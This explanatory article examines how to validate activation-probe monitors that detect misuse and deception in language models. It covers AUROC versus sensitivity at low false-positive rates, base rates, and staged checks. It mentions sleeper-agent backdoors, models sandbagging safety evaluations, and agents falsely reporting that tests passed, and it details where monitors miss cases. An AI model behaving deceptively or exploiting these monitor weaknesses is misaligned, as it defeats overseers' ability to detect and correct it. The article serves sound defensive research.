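# Validating internal safety monitors: from average differences to detectors that work on single cases

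## What is an internal monitor, and what would it mean to validate one?

An internal monitor is a small classifier that reads some of the numbers a large language model computes while processing text. It converts them into a score for one kind of unwanted behaviour and triggers an action when the score passes a threshold. AI companies use such monitors mainly to catch users who want help with cyberattacks or weapons, and researchers also hope to use them to catch models that lie. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed the misuse monitors Google now runs in its Gemini models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places internal monitors at "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and human responders.

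Validating a monitor means gathering evidence that it works on individual transcripts. A transcript is the record of an exchange with the model, including any tools the model used. Someone who receives an alarm has to decide what to do about a particular user or reply, but much of the published evidence concerns how scores differ on average between two collections of transcripts.

The usual alternative is a text monitor, typically a second language model that evaluates the visible text. Text monitors can be accurate, but Kramár and colleagues note that checking every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost. An internal monitor reuses computation the main model has already done. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built one with about 350,000 parameters for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. It reduced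 output throughput by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, provided it ran on its own graphics processor.

### From activations to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own long list of numbers, called activations. In Beam, the list has 5,120 entries per token at the layer that Alfano and colleagues use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as carrying rich information about a model's computations while remaining "opaque to a human reader". No entry is labelled "harmful", but one can search for a weighted sum of the entries that tends to be high on harmful text and low on harmless text.

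A probe is a small classifier that performs this search. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline method, which is to fit a logistic regression to one layer's activations on a labelled dataset. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) gives a more detailed example, in which the aim was to detect requests for help with biological weapons.

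They began with about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to extract weapons information and half harmless. Language models wrote all of these prompts, and the researchers disguised many of them with ciphers, foreign languages and jailbreak templates (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals). They then ran each prompt through the main model, recorded the activations at one layer, and averaged them over the tokens, which leaves a single list of numbers per prompt. Call that list h. The probe's score is

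score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for each entry of h, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing w and b so that scores are near 1 for the harmful prompts and near 0 for the rest. A penalty on large weights makes the fit rely less on chance patterns in the training set. Fitting does not change the language model.

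Because the sum is linear, computing w·h for every token and then averaging gives the same result, and Kramár and colleagues write it this way. One dangerous sentence in a very long file barely changes the mean, so Cunningham and colleagues tried a running average, in which each new token's score counts for half and the previous average for the other half, and took its highest value. When Kramár and colleagues compared linear probes of both types on cyber misuse, the plain mean missed 99.13% of attacks placed in very long prompts, while a running-average version missed only 1.73%. But the running average also flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts, against 0.5% for the mean. So the balance between missed attacks and false alarms depends on how token scores are combined as well as on the threshold. More recent probes replace the averaging with small neural networks that learn which tokens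 matter.

A threshold turns the score into a yes or no. Developers normally set it on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of the training set. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted total of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless but suspicious-looking security question 2. Those weights reflect a judgement about what a production service can tolerate, and another operator could reasonably choose others. Alfano and colleagues instead let the monitor flag at most 5% of the harmless validation transcripts, or 1% in a stricter setting.

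A probe becomes an internal monitor only once it has both a threshold for raising an alarm and an action that follows the alarm. The system might refuse the request or pass the exchange to a slower, better judge. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic system in which an alarm from the first-stage classifier, which uses little compute, leads to a second classifier instead of a refusal, so the first stage can flag a larger share of traffic.

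### Misuse and deception are different targets

A misuse monitor is meant to detect a harmful request, a harmful answer, or both. If a user asks for working malware and the model refuses, only the request is harmful. Kramár and colleagues studied requests only. Alfano and colleagues split each conversation into chunks, labelled each chunk, and set separate thresholds for the user's side and the model's side. At their stricter setting, the probe caught 71.4% of harmful requests but 62.3% of harmful assistance; at the looser setting, it caught 94.7% and 92.4%. With a single label for each conversation, they could not have measured this difference or checked whether the alarm stops once the model has refused.

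Deception is harder to define, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) restrict their target to "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. In the simplest cases the evidence is in the transcript, as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user that it passed. Other lies can't be identified from the text alone. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues compare two model organisms (models deliberately trained to show a bad behaviour so that researchers can test detectors on them) that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so the same words are a lie in one transcript and honest in the other. The possibility of detecting such lies is a large part of the appeal of looking inside the model.

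This definition does not require intent to deceive, and it excludes statements that are true but misleading. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) adopt a similar definition in *Did you lie?* and acknowledge that everyday usage usually requires deceptive intent as well. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues aim at something broader in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, testing on a model that conceals insider trading and one that underperforms on purpose in safety evaluations. Researchers disagree about how to establish a model's beliefs or intentions, but a monitor's good results on knowing falsehoods are not evidence that it can detect a model misleading by leaving things out.

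The training examples rarely resemble the behavior a probe is meant to detect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. In 2024 Anthropic built a detector for models with a hidden trigger, using little more than the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the answers yes and no. It performed strongly on those models, though the researchers left open whether it would work on deception that nobody had trained into a model. A probe picks up whatever separates its two sets of examples, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that theirs sometimes fires when a text is merely about deception.

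### Why compare a monitor to a biomarker?

Medicine has long used indirect measurements like these. In *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery*, Loth, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) use "biomarker" to mean a characteristic measured objectively to indicate a normal process in the body, a disease process, or a response to treatment. It may come from a blood sample, a gene test, a brain scan or an eye-tracking task. They add the requirement that matters most here, that a biomarker should make reliable predictions about an individual. Their example of success is HER2, a breast cancer marker that identifies patients suited to a particular drug. Among patients positive for the marker, the drug cut the risk of death by 33%.

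Like a blood test result, a probe score is a number that researchers found by comparing groups. It stands in for something they cannot observe directly, and someone then uses it to decide about a single case. In the autism research that Loth and colleagues surveyed, over 95% of studies left the words "on average" out of their abstracts, so a difference between group means read as a fact about every autistic person. "The probe detects deception" can likewise present an average difference as a fact about every case. The comparison has limits, because a user can rephrase a request until the score drops, which a patient cannot do with a blood test.

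### Counting alarms against the truth

Take an invented example. A monitor scores 100 transcripts that are truly bad and 100 that are truly harmless. Some independent procedure, the reference standard, has settled which are which. With the threshold at 0.5, the results are:

| | Truly bad | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 10 |
| No alarm | 20 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of bad transcripts that set off an alarm, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. AI papers usually call it recall or the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that set off an alarm, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Medical papers tend to report specificity (90% here), which is one minus the false positive rate. Each of these figures uses only one column of the table. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms set off by bad transcripts, uses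 the top row (80 out of 90) and would fall steeply if bad transcripts were rare.

Both rates change when the threshold moves. Suppose the 200 scores fall like this:

| Score | Truly bad | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 30 | 9 |
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 90 |

Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the false positive rate to 1% but also lowers sensitivity to 50%. Neither threshold is the correct one, so researchers often compare detectors using the AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses at random.

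The AUROC can be calculated from the tables by comparing each bad transcript with each harmless one, which makes 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. The 50 bad transcripts in the top band rank above the 99 harmless ones in the lower bands, which gives 4,950 pairs. The 30 in the middle band rank above the 90 harmless ones at the bottom, which gives 2,700 more. In another 2,120 pairs, both transcripts are in the same band. Each of these counts as half, adding 1,060. The total is 8,710 out of 10,000, an AUROC of 0.871.

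AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the pair count. In the example, 0.81 of the 0.871 comes from false positive rates above 10%, where few services could operate. For much the same reason, Cunningham and colleagues considered ordinary AUROC unreliable for their purpose and used a version that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

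### Three claims that are easy to run together

The weakest claim one can make for a monitor is that deceptive transcripts score higher on average than honest ones. When this holds, the activations carry some information related to the label, which is a reason to investigate further. But a difference in averages does not give a threshold or an error rate.

A stronger claim is that the detector classifies single cases at a threshold fixed beforehand, with a stated sensitivity and false positive rate. A high AUROC does not establish this. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using AI agents, a probe for falsified statements reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for 2% false positives, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The threshold can also be wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 95–99%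 of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of unrelated chat. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, and after correction the sensitivity fell to 73.2%. Such an error does not change the AUROC, which is calculated without choosing a threshold.

Validating a monitor also requires saying what counts as a case. The headline result of Alfano and colleagues uses two different units: their probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks at a setting where it flagged 5.44% of harmless transcripts in the test data. Counted by chunk, the false positive rate was 10.83%. The false alarms were concentrated in conversations that also contained something harmful, where the probe flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks, compared with 0.80% of the chunks in wholly harmless conversations. Which figure matters depends on whether an alarm interrupts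 one reply or ends the session.

The claim an operator cares about most is that the alarms are worth acting on. Whether that is true depends on facts outside the detector, such as how often the behaviour occurs, how much harm a false alarm does, and whether another check would have caught the case anyway. The probe of Alfano and colleagues flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, or about 18 sessions. If an alarm ends the session, 18 people lose their work for nothing. If it sends the transcript to a second model for review, the false alarms only use a little computing time. An operator could therefore consistently accept the monitor for review and reject it for blocking, even with the same detector and threshold.

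Cooney and colleagues make a similar distinction for lie detectors. They think current methods could plausibly provide one signal among several in an audit, but are far from being able to support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Evidence for a monitor therefore has to be tied to an intended use, which specifies what the monitor detects, in which model and traffic, and what happens when it raises an alarm. For example, "flags knowing falsehoods in the final reports of this coding agent, for review by a person the same day" can be tested, while "detects deception" is too vague.

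## Why can a large average difference still give a poor detector?

Researchers who compare two groups of scores usually ask first whether the averages differ significantly, which means by more than chance alone would often produce. The answer depends partly on how many cases they collected. Effect size, written d, leaves that number out. It is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread within a group. With n cases per group, the usual test statistic is roughly

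d × √(n/2)

and by convention a difference counts as significant when this exceeds 1.96.

An effect size of d = 0.05 means the group averages differ by one-twentieth of a standard deviation. With 100 cases per group, this gives an unremarkable test statistic of 0.35. With 10,000 per group, the statistic is 3.54, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about four times in 10,000 (a p-value of 0.0004). But the larger sample doesn't change how much the scores overlap. If both groups follow a bell curve, the two curves share 98% of their area, and a random bad case outscores a random harmless one 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. AI researchers can easily get samples this large, because a language model can write thousands of test prompts. A tiny p-value is therefore weak evidence that a probe can sort individual transcripts.

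Genetics has extreme examples of this problem. In *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies*, Jakobsdottir, Gorin and colleagues (2009) looked at 12 gene variants linked to type 2 diabetes, with p-values as low as 10⁻³⁴. A model using all 12 had an AUROC of only 0.64. Two variants linked to prostate cancer, with p-values of 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹⁴, reached 0.56. Three variants for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, reached 0.79, but a threshold that caught 74% of patients also wrongly flagged 31% of people without the disease. The associations are real, and Jakobsdottir and colleagues consider them very valuable for working out what causes a disease, but they are not much help in identifying who has it.

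### From effect size to sensitivity

If harmless and bad transcripts both have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, d determines both the AUROC and the sensitivity at any false positive rate. On a scale where the average for harmless transcripts is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the average for bad transcripts is d.

For the AUROC, draw one bad and one harmless transcript at random and subtract the harmless score from the bad one. The result also follows a normal distribution, with average d. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, because the variances of independent quantities add, so its standard deviation is √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

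AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

For the sensitivity, put the threshold z standard deviations above the harmless average. A false positive rate of 1% requires z = 2.33, and a rate of 0.1% requires z = 3.09. The average bad transcript lies d − z above the threshold, or below it if d is smaller than z, so

sensitivity = Φ(d − z).

| Effect size d | AUROC | Sensitivity at 1% false positives | Sensitivity at 0.1% false positives |
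|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.714 | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| 1.66 | 0.880 | 25.3% | 7.6% |
| 2.7 | 0.972 | 64.6% | 34.8% |
| 3.29 | 0.990 | 83.2% | 57.9% |

Psychologists call an effect size (d) of 0.8 large. A detector with that effect size catches only about one bad case in sixteen at a 1% false positive rate, because the average bad transcript still scores 1.5 standard deviations below the threshold. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 misses 42% of bad cases at a 0.1% false positive rate. Catching 90% of them at that rate would require a d of 4.37, or an AUROC of 0.999, so the third decimal place of an AUROC can matter a good deal when very few false alarms are acceptable.

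For weak probes, the formula can come close to observed results. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for five probes on deceptive text unlike their training data. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.72, and their sensitivities at a 1% false positive rate ranged from 1.8% to 7.5%. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.722, equivalent to d = 0.83. The formula predicts that a probe with this d would catch 6.8% of the deceptive cases at that false positive rate, and this probe caught 7.5%.

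The value of d depends on the scale of the scores. Rice and Harris (2005), in *Comparing Effect Sizes in Follow-Up Studies*, which includes a table for converting between d, AUROC and correlation, note that d strictly applies only when equal steps in the score mean equal amounts of whatever it measures. A probe's scores may not meet this condition. Squashing the raw weighted sum into a value between 0 and 1 changes d but keeps the transcripts in the same order, so the AUROC and the sensitivity at any given false positive rate stay the same. It is therefore safer to convert a published AUROC to the equivalent d than to trust a d calculated from whichever version of the score a paper used.

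### What the averages hide in autism research

Loth and colleagues simulated how many autistic people would look unusual on a measure at various effect sizes. They drew scores for an autistic group and a comparison group from normal distributions, then calculated the share of the autistic group that fell within one standard deviation of the comparison average. That range includes 68% of the comparison group. The autistic share was 67% at d = 0.2, 63% at d = 0.5, and 48% at d = 1, which they call a large effect.

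Researchers often treat 80% sensitivity with 80% specificity as acceptable for diagnosis, and Loth and colleagues put the effect size needed for this at d = 1.66. By the calculation that reproduces their other percentages, 25% of cases would still fall within one standard deviation of the comparison average, so the 40% they report looks too high. The benchmark is lenient for a monitor, because 80% specificity means an alarm on one harmless transcript in five. With a threshold strict enough to reduce this to one in a hundred, the same marker catches only a quarter of the bad cases. Loth and colleagues give d = 2.7 for a marker that separates 75% of cases from more than 97.5% of the comparison group.

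Published autism effects are far smaller than this. Loth and colleagues used one meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) per research area. The largest effects, up to d = 1.1, came from tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think or feel. The effect was 0.8 for emotion recognition, 0.4 to 0.5 for eye-tracking, 0.36 for the timing of one brain response to faces, and 0.21 for the thickness of the brain's cortex. On the normal model, even a theory-of-mind test with d = 1.1 would identify only 11% of autistic people at a 1% false positive rate.

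Small studies also measure the overlap between groups poorly. In simulations with a true effect of 0.2 and 100 people per group, the share of autistic people within one standard deviation of the comparison average ranged from 60% to 75%. With 20 per group, which is typical of the older autism literature, it ranged from 40% to 85%. A small sample may therefore not show whether an interesting difference is useful, while a large enough sample can make even a trivial difference statistically significant.

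A measure may still be useful when the average difference is small. The difference may come from a minority with very unusual scores, while the rest of the group scores like the comparison group. For example, about 30% of autistic people have raised blood serotonin. Loth and colleagues also describe cases in which the averages are identical because unusually high scores in one subgroup cancel out unusually low scores in another, as might happen if some people had unusually strong connections between brain regions and others had unusually weak ones. They argue that a marker for even 5% to 10% of patients could be clinically useful if it accurately predicted how those patients would develop or respond to treatment.

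Suppose a probe gives 90% of deceptive transcripts the same distribution of scores as honest ones, and scores the remaining 10% four standard deviations higher on average. Its AUROC is 0.55, so most researchers would probably abandon it. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it catches 8.3% of the deceptive transcripts, slightly more than a bell-curve detector with an AUROC of 0.88. At a false positive rate of 1%, the bell-curve detector is well ahead, catching 25% against the probe's 10%. If the high-scoring 10% all came from one identifiable kind of deception, the probe would detect that kind well but be no use for the rest.

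*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a lie detector separated truthful responses almost perfectly from lies the model had been told to produce, but barely at all from lies it produced without instruction. A single average over both kinds of lie would not describe the detector's performance on either, and an operator would mostly care about the uninstructed lies.

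### Real scores depart from the bell curve

At low false positive rates, a detector's sensitivity depends on the harmless transcripts with the highest scores. These transcripts are unusual, so there is little reason to expect them to follow a curve fitted to ordinary ones. The best-known example is the detector Anthropic built in 2024 for models with a hidden trigger.

These "sleeper agents" are model organisms. The main one wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. To build a probe, Anthropic took a yes-or-no question, such as "Are you a helpful AI?", and subtracted the activations for one answer from the activations for the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. The probe used only activations from the prompt, before the model had written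 any code. The AUROC was 99.3% with the question above and more than 99% with similar questions.

Rozenshteyn, whose background is in data privacy, responded to this work on the forum LessWrong. He asked anyone presenting a classifier for misalignment to report its sensitivity at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. He also asked them to plot the ROC curve with both axes on a logarithmic scale, so that the region of very low false positive rates is wide enough to read. A reply gave these three sensitivities for Anthropic's main plot. The table below compares them with the normal model's predictions for an AUROC of 0.99 and with the results for the falsification probe from *AgentDecept*, the benchmark of tool-using agents.

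| Probe | False positive rate | Sensitivity predicted from the AUROC | Sensitivity observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AUROC about 0.99 | 5% | 95% | 96.8% |
| | 1% | 83% | 89.5% |
| | 0.1% | 58% | 25.6% |
| *AgentDecept*, AUROC 0.979 | 5% | 89% | 100% |
| | 2% | 79% | 56.8% |
| | 1% | 71% | 18.9% |

Both probes beat the prediction at a false positive rate of 5% but fall well short of it at the strictest setting. If the scores followed bell curves, the sleeper-agent probe's results at 5% and 1% would imply that it catches about two-thirds of the dangerous prompts at 0.1%. It caught a quarter. The likely explanation is that a small number of harmless prompts have very high scores. To keep the false positive rate at 0.1%, the threshold has to be higher than the scores of all but one in a thousand harmless prompts, so a few high-scoring ones could be enough to push it above the scores of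 most dangerous prompts too.

A high AUROC was also fairly easy to get on these models. When Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, most made poor detectors, but the best reached 95.3%. The researchers found that the difference between prompts that would set off the bad behaviour and prompts that wouldn't was unusually prominent in the activations. They suspect the training that inserted the trigger may be partly responsible. The same method found nothing in a model without that training, as it should. But a model that became deceptive in some other way might not represent the difference so clearly, and then even the 25.6% would be optimistic.

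The *AgentDecept* figures need more caution because they rest on only 37 deceptive trajectories (complete records of an agent's work on a task). The probe caught 7 of them at 1%, 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. The deceptive agents were Gemini models, whose activations the researchers could not read, so the researchers replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained the probe on that model's activations. The result therefore concerns what one model computes while reading another's deception, which may differ from what a model computes while deceiving.

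### One false alarm rate can hide another

*AgentDecept* counts sensitivity by trajectory but false positives by turn, meaning one step of the agent's work. This flatters the probe, because a long trajectory gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works through the arithmetic. If each of n turns has a false positive rate p, and false alarms on different turns are independent, then the chance of at least one false alarm is

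1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If false alarms are independent across turns, a false-alarm rate of 5% per turn gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten turns. Trajectories in *AgentDecept* average 16 turns, so a rate of 2% per turn could mean a false alarm on 28% of honest trajectories. The true figure is probably lower because false alarms tend to cluster in the same transcripts, but the benchmark's results don't show how much lower.

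Gao also tested monitors with thresholds fixed beforehand on separate data, and his results show that a high AUROC can mislead even without a bad tail. One monitor, which combined activations with features of the text to detect high-stakes conversations, had an AUROC of 0.957. Yet with a threshold meant to allow at most 5% false alarms, it caught only 64% of those conversations. Only 69 harmless cases were available for setting the threshold, and Gao's method sets a stricter threshold when data are scarce, so the actual false positive rate was 0.7%. The monitor's scores were fine, since the normal model predicts a sensitivity of only 48% at that rate.

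Another monitor, which was meant to predict whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in the data it was reading, did much worse. Its AUROC for single attempts was 0.922, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Every score in the test was below the threshold, so it raised no false alarms either. Gao had set the threshold using the highest score from up to ten attempts at each task, whereas the AUROC compared attempts one by one, and so the high AUROC did not reveal the problem. The number of cases is small, and Gao considers the result too thin to support general conclusions.

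A detector with a lower AUROC can work better at the setting an operator needs. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a monitor to do well at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold intended to give a 10% false positive rate, its sensitivity rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and it raised fewer false alarms. The method isn't reliable, because a version aimed at 5% cut sensitivity at that setting from 71.9% to 57.4%.

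### What an AUROC guarantees

It is possible to say what an AUROC guarantees without assuming bell curves or anything else about the scores. Write A for the AUROC and s for the sensitivity at a false positive rate α. Sensitivity never falls as the threshold is lowered, so to the left of α on the ROC curve it is at most s, and to the right it is at most 1. The area under the curve is therefore at most αs + (1 − α). Rearranging gives

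s ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/α.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 must have a sensitivity of at least 80% at a 5% false positive rate, but at 1% the guaranteed minimum is zero. It could miss every bad case at that setting if the top 1% of harmless transcripts scored higher than all the bad ones and the bad ones scored higher than all the other harmless ones. For *AgentDecept*, with an AUROC of 0.979, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero at a false positive rate of 2.1%, so its two disappointing results are both consistent with its AUROC. Real detectors usually beat the minimum, often by a lot, but you can't tell from the AUROC alone whether a particular detector does.

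Rozenshteyn took his proposal from privacy research, where the same argument had taken place a few years earlier. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, studied attacks that try to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data. One simple attack was right 60% of the time on an even mix of examples from inside and outside the training data. Among the 1% of examples it rated most likely to be in the training data, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% it identified no training examples. Its accuracy came from being very good at recognising examples that were *not* in the training data. Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting sensitivity at very low false positive rates and always showing the full curve on logarithmic axes, since a single point is convenient for comparison but can mislead.

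Research on lie detectors has only partly followed this advice. *Probing and Steering* reports sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate alongside each AUROC. Moustafa, Feser and Mai, in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), keep AUROC as their main measure and leave strict false positive rates to future work. They do so because they want to know how a model's activations represent different types of lie, and a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold is appropriate for that question. It would be a mistake, though, for others to cite the AUROC as evidence that a detector is ready to use.

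A practical obstacle is that low false positive rates take a lot of harmless data to measure. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* leaves the entry blank for any test set with fewer than 100 harmless cases, since a single false alarm there already exceeds 1%. Setting a threshold that will hold up on new data takes more. Gao gives the minimum number of independent harmless cases needed to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is no higher than α:

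m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α).

Setting a threshold for a false positive rate of 5% takes at least 59 harmless cases, a rate of 1% takes at least 299, and a rate of 0.1% takes at least 2,995. With only the minimum number of cases, the threshold has to be the highest harmless score in the set, so one unusually high-scoring transcript can ruin the monitor's sensitivity. These minimums also hold only if future traffic resembles the test data. One of Gao's four experiments had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to set a threshold even for a 10% false positive rate, although the monitor's AUROC was 0.874.

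## What does an alarm mean when the behaviour is rare, and which measures show it?

The chance that an alarm is true depends on the monitor's sensitivity, its false positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of monitored transcripts that are bad. When bad transcripts are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor flags only a small share of the harmless ones, because there are so many of them.

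Suppose a service handles a million transcripts, 100 of them bad, and its monitor catches 95 of the bad ones, a sensitivity of 95%. If the false positive rate is 1%, the monitor also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless transcripts. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are then true, a positive predictive value of 0.9%.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
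| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The general formula is Bayes' rule. Write π for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and α for the false positive rate. Transcripts that are both bad and flagged make up a share πs of the traffic, and transcripts that are harmless but flagged make up (1 − π)α. The predictive value is the first share divided by the total:

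PPV = πs / (πs + (1 − π)α).

It is often easier to work with odds, which here means true alarms divided by false ones:

odds that an alarm is true = π/(1 − π) × s/α.

The term π/(1 − π) is the odds that a transcript is bad before seeing its score, here 1:9,999. The term s/α, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times as likely the monitor is to flag a bad transcript as a harmless one. At a false positive rate of 1%, this ratio is 95, so an alarm raises the odds from 1:9,999 to 95:9,999.

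The odds form shows that lowering the false positive rate can help far more than raising sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 95% to 100% multiplies the odds that an alarm is true by only 1.05, whereas cutting the false positive rate to a tenth multiplies them by ten. The same formula gives the false positive rate needed for a chosen share of true alarms. For half of the alarms to be true, the rate has to be about 0.0095%. For nine in ten to be true, the monitor can flag only one harmless transcript in about 95,000.

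Keeping sensitivity at 95% for every threshold, as in the table, is optimistic. If scores follow the bell curves of the previous section, a monitor that catches 95% of true cases at a false positive rate of 1% catches 81% at 0.1% and 60% at 0.01%. The predictive values at those two stricter thresholds then fall to 7.5% and 37.5%, respectively.

### Screening employees for spies

The same arithmetic decided a long argument about lie detection in people. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether US agencies should screen their staff with polygraph tests, which record heart rate and similar signals during questioning. It includes a calculation that assumes 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an AUROC of 0.90.

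| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |

The stricter threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would be right 99.9% of the time. The Council thought real polygraph screening would be less accurate than the table suggests, and concluded that the choice between the two thresholds was unacceptable for screening Department of Energy staff.

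By contrast, when the same test and thresholds are used on 10,000 criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty. The National Research Council compared the two cases using a "false positive index", the number of false alarms for each true one, which is the inverse of the odds formula. The index is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is guilty than when one in two is. Over the ranges the Council examined, the base rate made more difference than the threshold or the accuracy of the test. Most test sets for monitors contain a large share of bad examples, so their results resemble the criminal case, while a service in operation is probably closer to the spy case.

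Passing the test is also weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. At the stricter threshold, 8 of the 9,959 employees who pass are spies, or 0.08%, compared with 0.1% of all employees. Yet the Council found that many officials believed someone who passed was "cleared". A monitor with a strict threshold and low sensitivity would give equally little reassurance about the transcripts it doesn't flag.

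The Council also pointed out that nobody knows the true base rate in any kind of screening, although rough bounds are possible. The rate depends heavily on the offence. Telling a spouse something classified, for example, is probably far more common than espionage. Similarly, an agent's reports may contain knowing falsehoods about whether a test passed much more often than deliberate sabotage. Any base rate used for a monitor therefore has to be the rate of the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

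### Steps, runs and users

An AI agent can take hundreds of steps on one task. By the formula given earlier for repeated checks, a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% per step would flag 18% of harmless runs that have 200 independent steps. If the million transcripts were runs of this length, the monitor would flag about 181,000 harmless ones. Even if it caught all 100 bad runs, only about one alarm in 1,800 would be true. Keeping the false positive rate for whole runs at 0.1% would require a rate per step of 0.0005%, or one harmless step in 200,000.

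As noted earlier, though, false alarms tend to cluster. In the most clustered case, a harmless run triggers an alarm at every step or at none, and the monitor flags only 0.1% of harmless runs. If no harmless run has more than one false alarm, it flags 20%. The same rate per step can produce any figure between these two, so an operator who intends to stop whole runs has to measure the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags.

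The base rate must use the same unit as the false positive rate. If each of the 100 bad runs contains a single bad step, then one run in 10,000 is bad but only one step in two million is. Putting a false positive rate per step and a base rate per run into Bayes' rule gives the wrong probability for both steps and runs. The unit also matters if an operator suspends accounts, because a user with 200 harmless conversations gives the monitor 200 chances to flag that user wrongly.

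### Sending alarms to a second check

Medicine often tests for rare conditions in stages. A cheap test with a low threshold picks out people for a more accurate test that would be too expensive or invasive to give to everyone, as when a biopsy follows a suspicious mammogram. The *Constitutional Classifiers++* system described earlier has the same structure.

In the running example, suppose the first check has a false positive rate of 1%, and the second has a sensitivity of 90% and the same false positive rate. The second check receives 95 bad transcripts and 9,999 harmless ones, so the base rate among its inputs is 0.9% instead of 0.01%. If the two checks make their errors independently, the second flags about 86 of the bad transcripts and 100 of the harmless ones. The predictive value is then 46%, although neither check alone exceeds 1%. In odds form, the two likelihood ratios multiply to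 give 95 × 90 = 8,550. About 14 bad transcripts get through because each check misses some.

The two checks are probably not independent, though. The harmless transcripts that reach the second check are those the first wrongly flagged, such as a lecture on malware or a novel about a poisoner, and the second may well flag them too. If it wrongly confirms 20% of them instead of 1%, the number of false alarms rises from 100 to 2,000 and the predictive value falls to 4.1%. An operator therefore needs to know the second check's false positive rate on transcripts that the first has already flagged, because its rate on ordinary traffic can be much lower.

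Correlated misses have the opposite effect. If the second check misses only bad transcripts that the first also missed, it loses none of the 95. The ideal second check would flag the same bad transcripts as the first, but none of the harmless ones that the first flags.

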